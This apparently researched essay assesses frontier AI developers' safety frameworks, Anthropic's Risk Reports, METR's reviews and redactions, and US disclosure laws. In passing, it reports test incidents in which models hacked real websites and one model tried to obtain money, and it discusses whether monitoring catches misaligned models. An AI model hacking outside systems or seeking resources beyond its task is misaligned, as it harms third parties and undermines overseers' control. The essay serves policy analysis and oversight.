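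These grades measure what outsiders can see. The panel relied largely on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company with an excellent private plan could get the same grade as one with no plan, so a low grade doesn't prove a developer lacks one. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI development, although it left the grading to the panel. The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, before the pauses of that summer.

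The frameworks themselves partly support the low grades. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists robustness as a safeguard, meaning users can't get a model to help with harmful tasks even if they try to trick it. The framework describes how OpenAI might test for robustness but not how it would make a model robust. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI has a method it doesn't want to reveal or has no method, which is the difficulty critics have with unwritten plans generally.

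### What Anthropic's Risk Reports revealed

Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk. The reports also explain why the company decided to go ahead. As of March, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained such decisions in a structured way.

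Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contained several admissions that a company protecting its image would rather have left out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed a more capable model that it used only internally and a lapse in its protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

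Mowshowitz had been skeptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of alarming information that it didn't have to. This is good evidence that a written duty to report can bring failures to light. But the filters were off for contractors the whole time Anthropic was preparing and publishing its February report. People outside the company had no practical way to discover this, so they had to wait until Anthropic found the problem and chose to describe it.

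Publication also let critics test Anthropic's reasoning against its record. The company argued that it would probably catch seriously misaligned behavior by monitoring its models. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had missed three incidents in which models hacked real websites during testing, and found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment, which raised some concerns that Mowshowitz shared. However, a company's own model can't replace an outside reviewer, particularly in judging whether people can trust that model.

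Publishing a report doesn't oblige a company to answer the questions it raises. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress lists questions about the hacking incidents that it says Anthropic didn't fully answer. One was whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents it found among 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Another was how an Anthropic model had tried to get money and how close it came.

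### METR's reviews and Anthropic's redactions

METR has examined Anthropic's reports more closely than most outsiders can. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's assessment of the risk of AI automating AI research. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic hadn't given enough evidence, and it expected the company to revise the report. One problem was that Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff, who may be poor judges of how much AI helps them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

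By November, METR had concluded that Anthropic's AI R&D was accelerating. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about 15 interviews with staff, from an investigation that lasted 11 weeks according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to thezvi, staff told METR that AI mostly helped people do research and did not yet do it alone. METR had found the gap in a written argument six months earlier, and it could not have made that kind of criticism if the plan had been unwritten.

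The findings also contradicted a more recent document, Anthropic's August report, in which the company said it didn't believe its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", in a passage quoted by NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

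The correction came 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old speed, it had by then made progress that would once have taken 32 weeks. Outside review that takes a few months becomes less useful as development accelerates, unless reviewers can work continuously inside the company.

Readers also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Outsiders can't check that figure because most of the reasoning behind it is missing.

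Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. That protection is useful because it stops a company from passing off a heavily edited review as complete, but it doesn't let anyone else find a mistake in METR's analysis.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so worsen the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons could be sincere, and either would lead to the same redactions,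 so readers can't tell how much each one mattered.

A review with less access had less confidential material to withhold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Closer access lets reviewers find things that a company's own report leaves out, but more of what they find is likely to be secret.

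METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on their permission, since a developer that disliked one review could decline the next. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

The scrutiny may still have had an effect. Zinner notes that Anthropic wrote in an earlier amendment to its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It was already preparing its own analysis, so it might have reached the same conclusion without METR. It also had a legal reason to be accurate, since investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. That risk can encourage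 a company to disclose bad news as well as to avoid promises.

### Whether disclosure laws reward vagueness

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

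Penalizing a developer for breaking its own rules gives it a reason to write vague ones. If two companies both test their models every 93 days, but one promised to test every 90 days and the other promised to test regularly, only the first has broken its promise. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late under an early version of its policy.

The fine would hardly matter to Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An official finding that it had violated its own safety framework would hurt more, because customers would hear about it and people suing the company could use it in court. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend using the word "regularly" in the framework.

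SB 53 limits this incentive. A framework must cover certain subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it protects model weights from theft, though the developer can choose its own thresholds. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Precise rules are therefore less risky to write, because a company that finds one unworkable can revise it openly instead of breaking it.

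So far, the laws seem to have led developers to publish more text without making it much more precise. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Its panel criticized the same frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits. This doesn't prove that fear of penalties caused the vagueness, since developers may, for example, have left out numbers because they were unsure where a threshold should be.

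Neither law requires an end-to-end safety plan. A developer that put one in its legally required framework would gain nothing under SB 53 and would give the state more promises to enforce, so it has a good reason to put the plan in a different document or not to write one. Anthropic already keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, separate from the compliance frameworks it uses for legal requirements such as those of SB 53. The company says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Whatever its reasons, its most ambitious safety goals are now in a document that it describes as containing no "hard commitments".

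### A playbook instead of a promise

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer has suggested that a developer present its plan as a playbook rather than an enforceable promise. The developer would say what it currently expects to do but remain free to do something else. This would remove much of the reason for staying silent, because changing a playbook is less embarrassing than breaking a promise, and it would be harder for a court to treat a stated expectation as a commitment. Outsiders could still criticize the plan's assumptions.

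Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest example. One of its goals is to record all important AI development work inside the company and use AI to search the records for security threats, worrying behavior by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution. That goal is much more specific than a promise to be careful, and Anthropic can drop it without breaking a rule.

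However, a list of goals is not yet a plan for reaching superintelligence safely, because the Roadmap could meet every goal even if the larger bet behind it was failing. For the developer that expects AI to do its alignment research, a useful playbook would name that bet, explain why the developer believes in it, and give the error rate at which the developer expects to change its mind. People should be able to see if the bet is failing, as they could with the assumption behind OpenAI's September pause.

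A playbook would be easy to ignore, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. If the error rate reached 30 in 100, the developer could announce that its expectations had changed. But it would have to do so publicly or leave in circulation a document its own staff knew was out of date. Outside reviewers who could see the error rate would make it harder to keep the outdated document in circulation.
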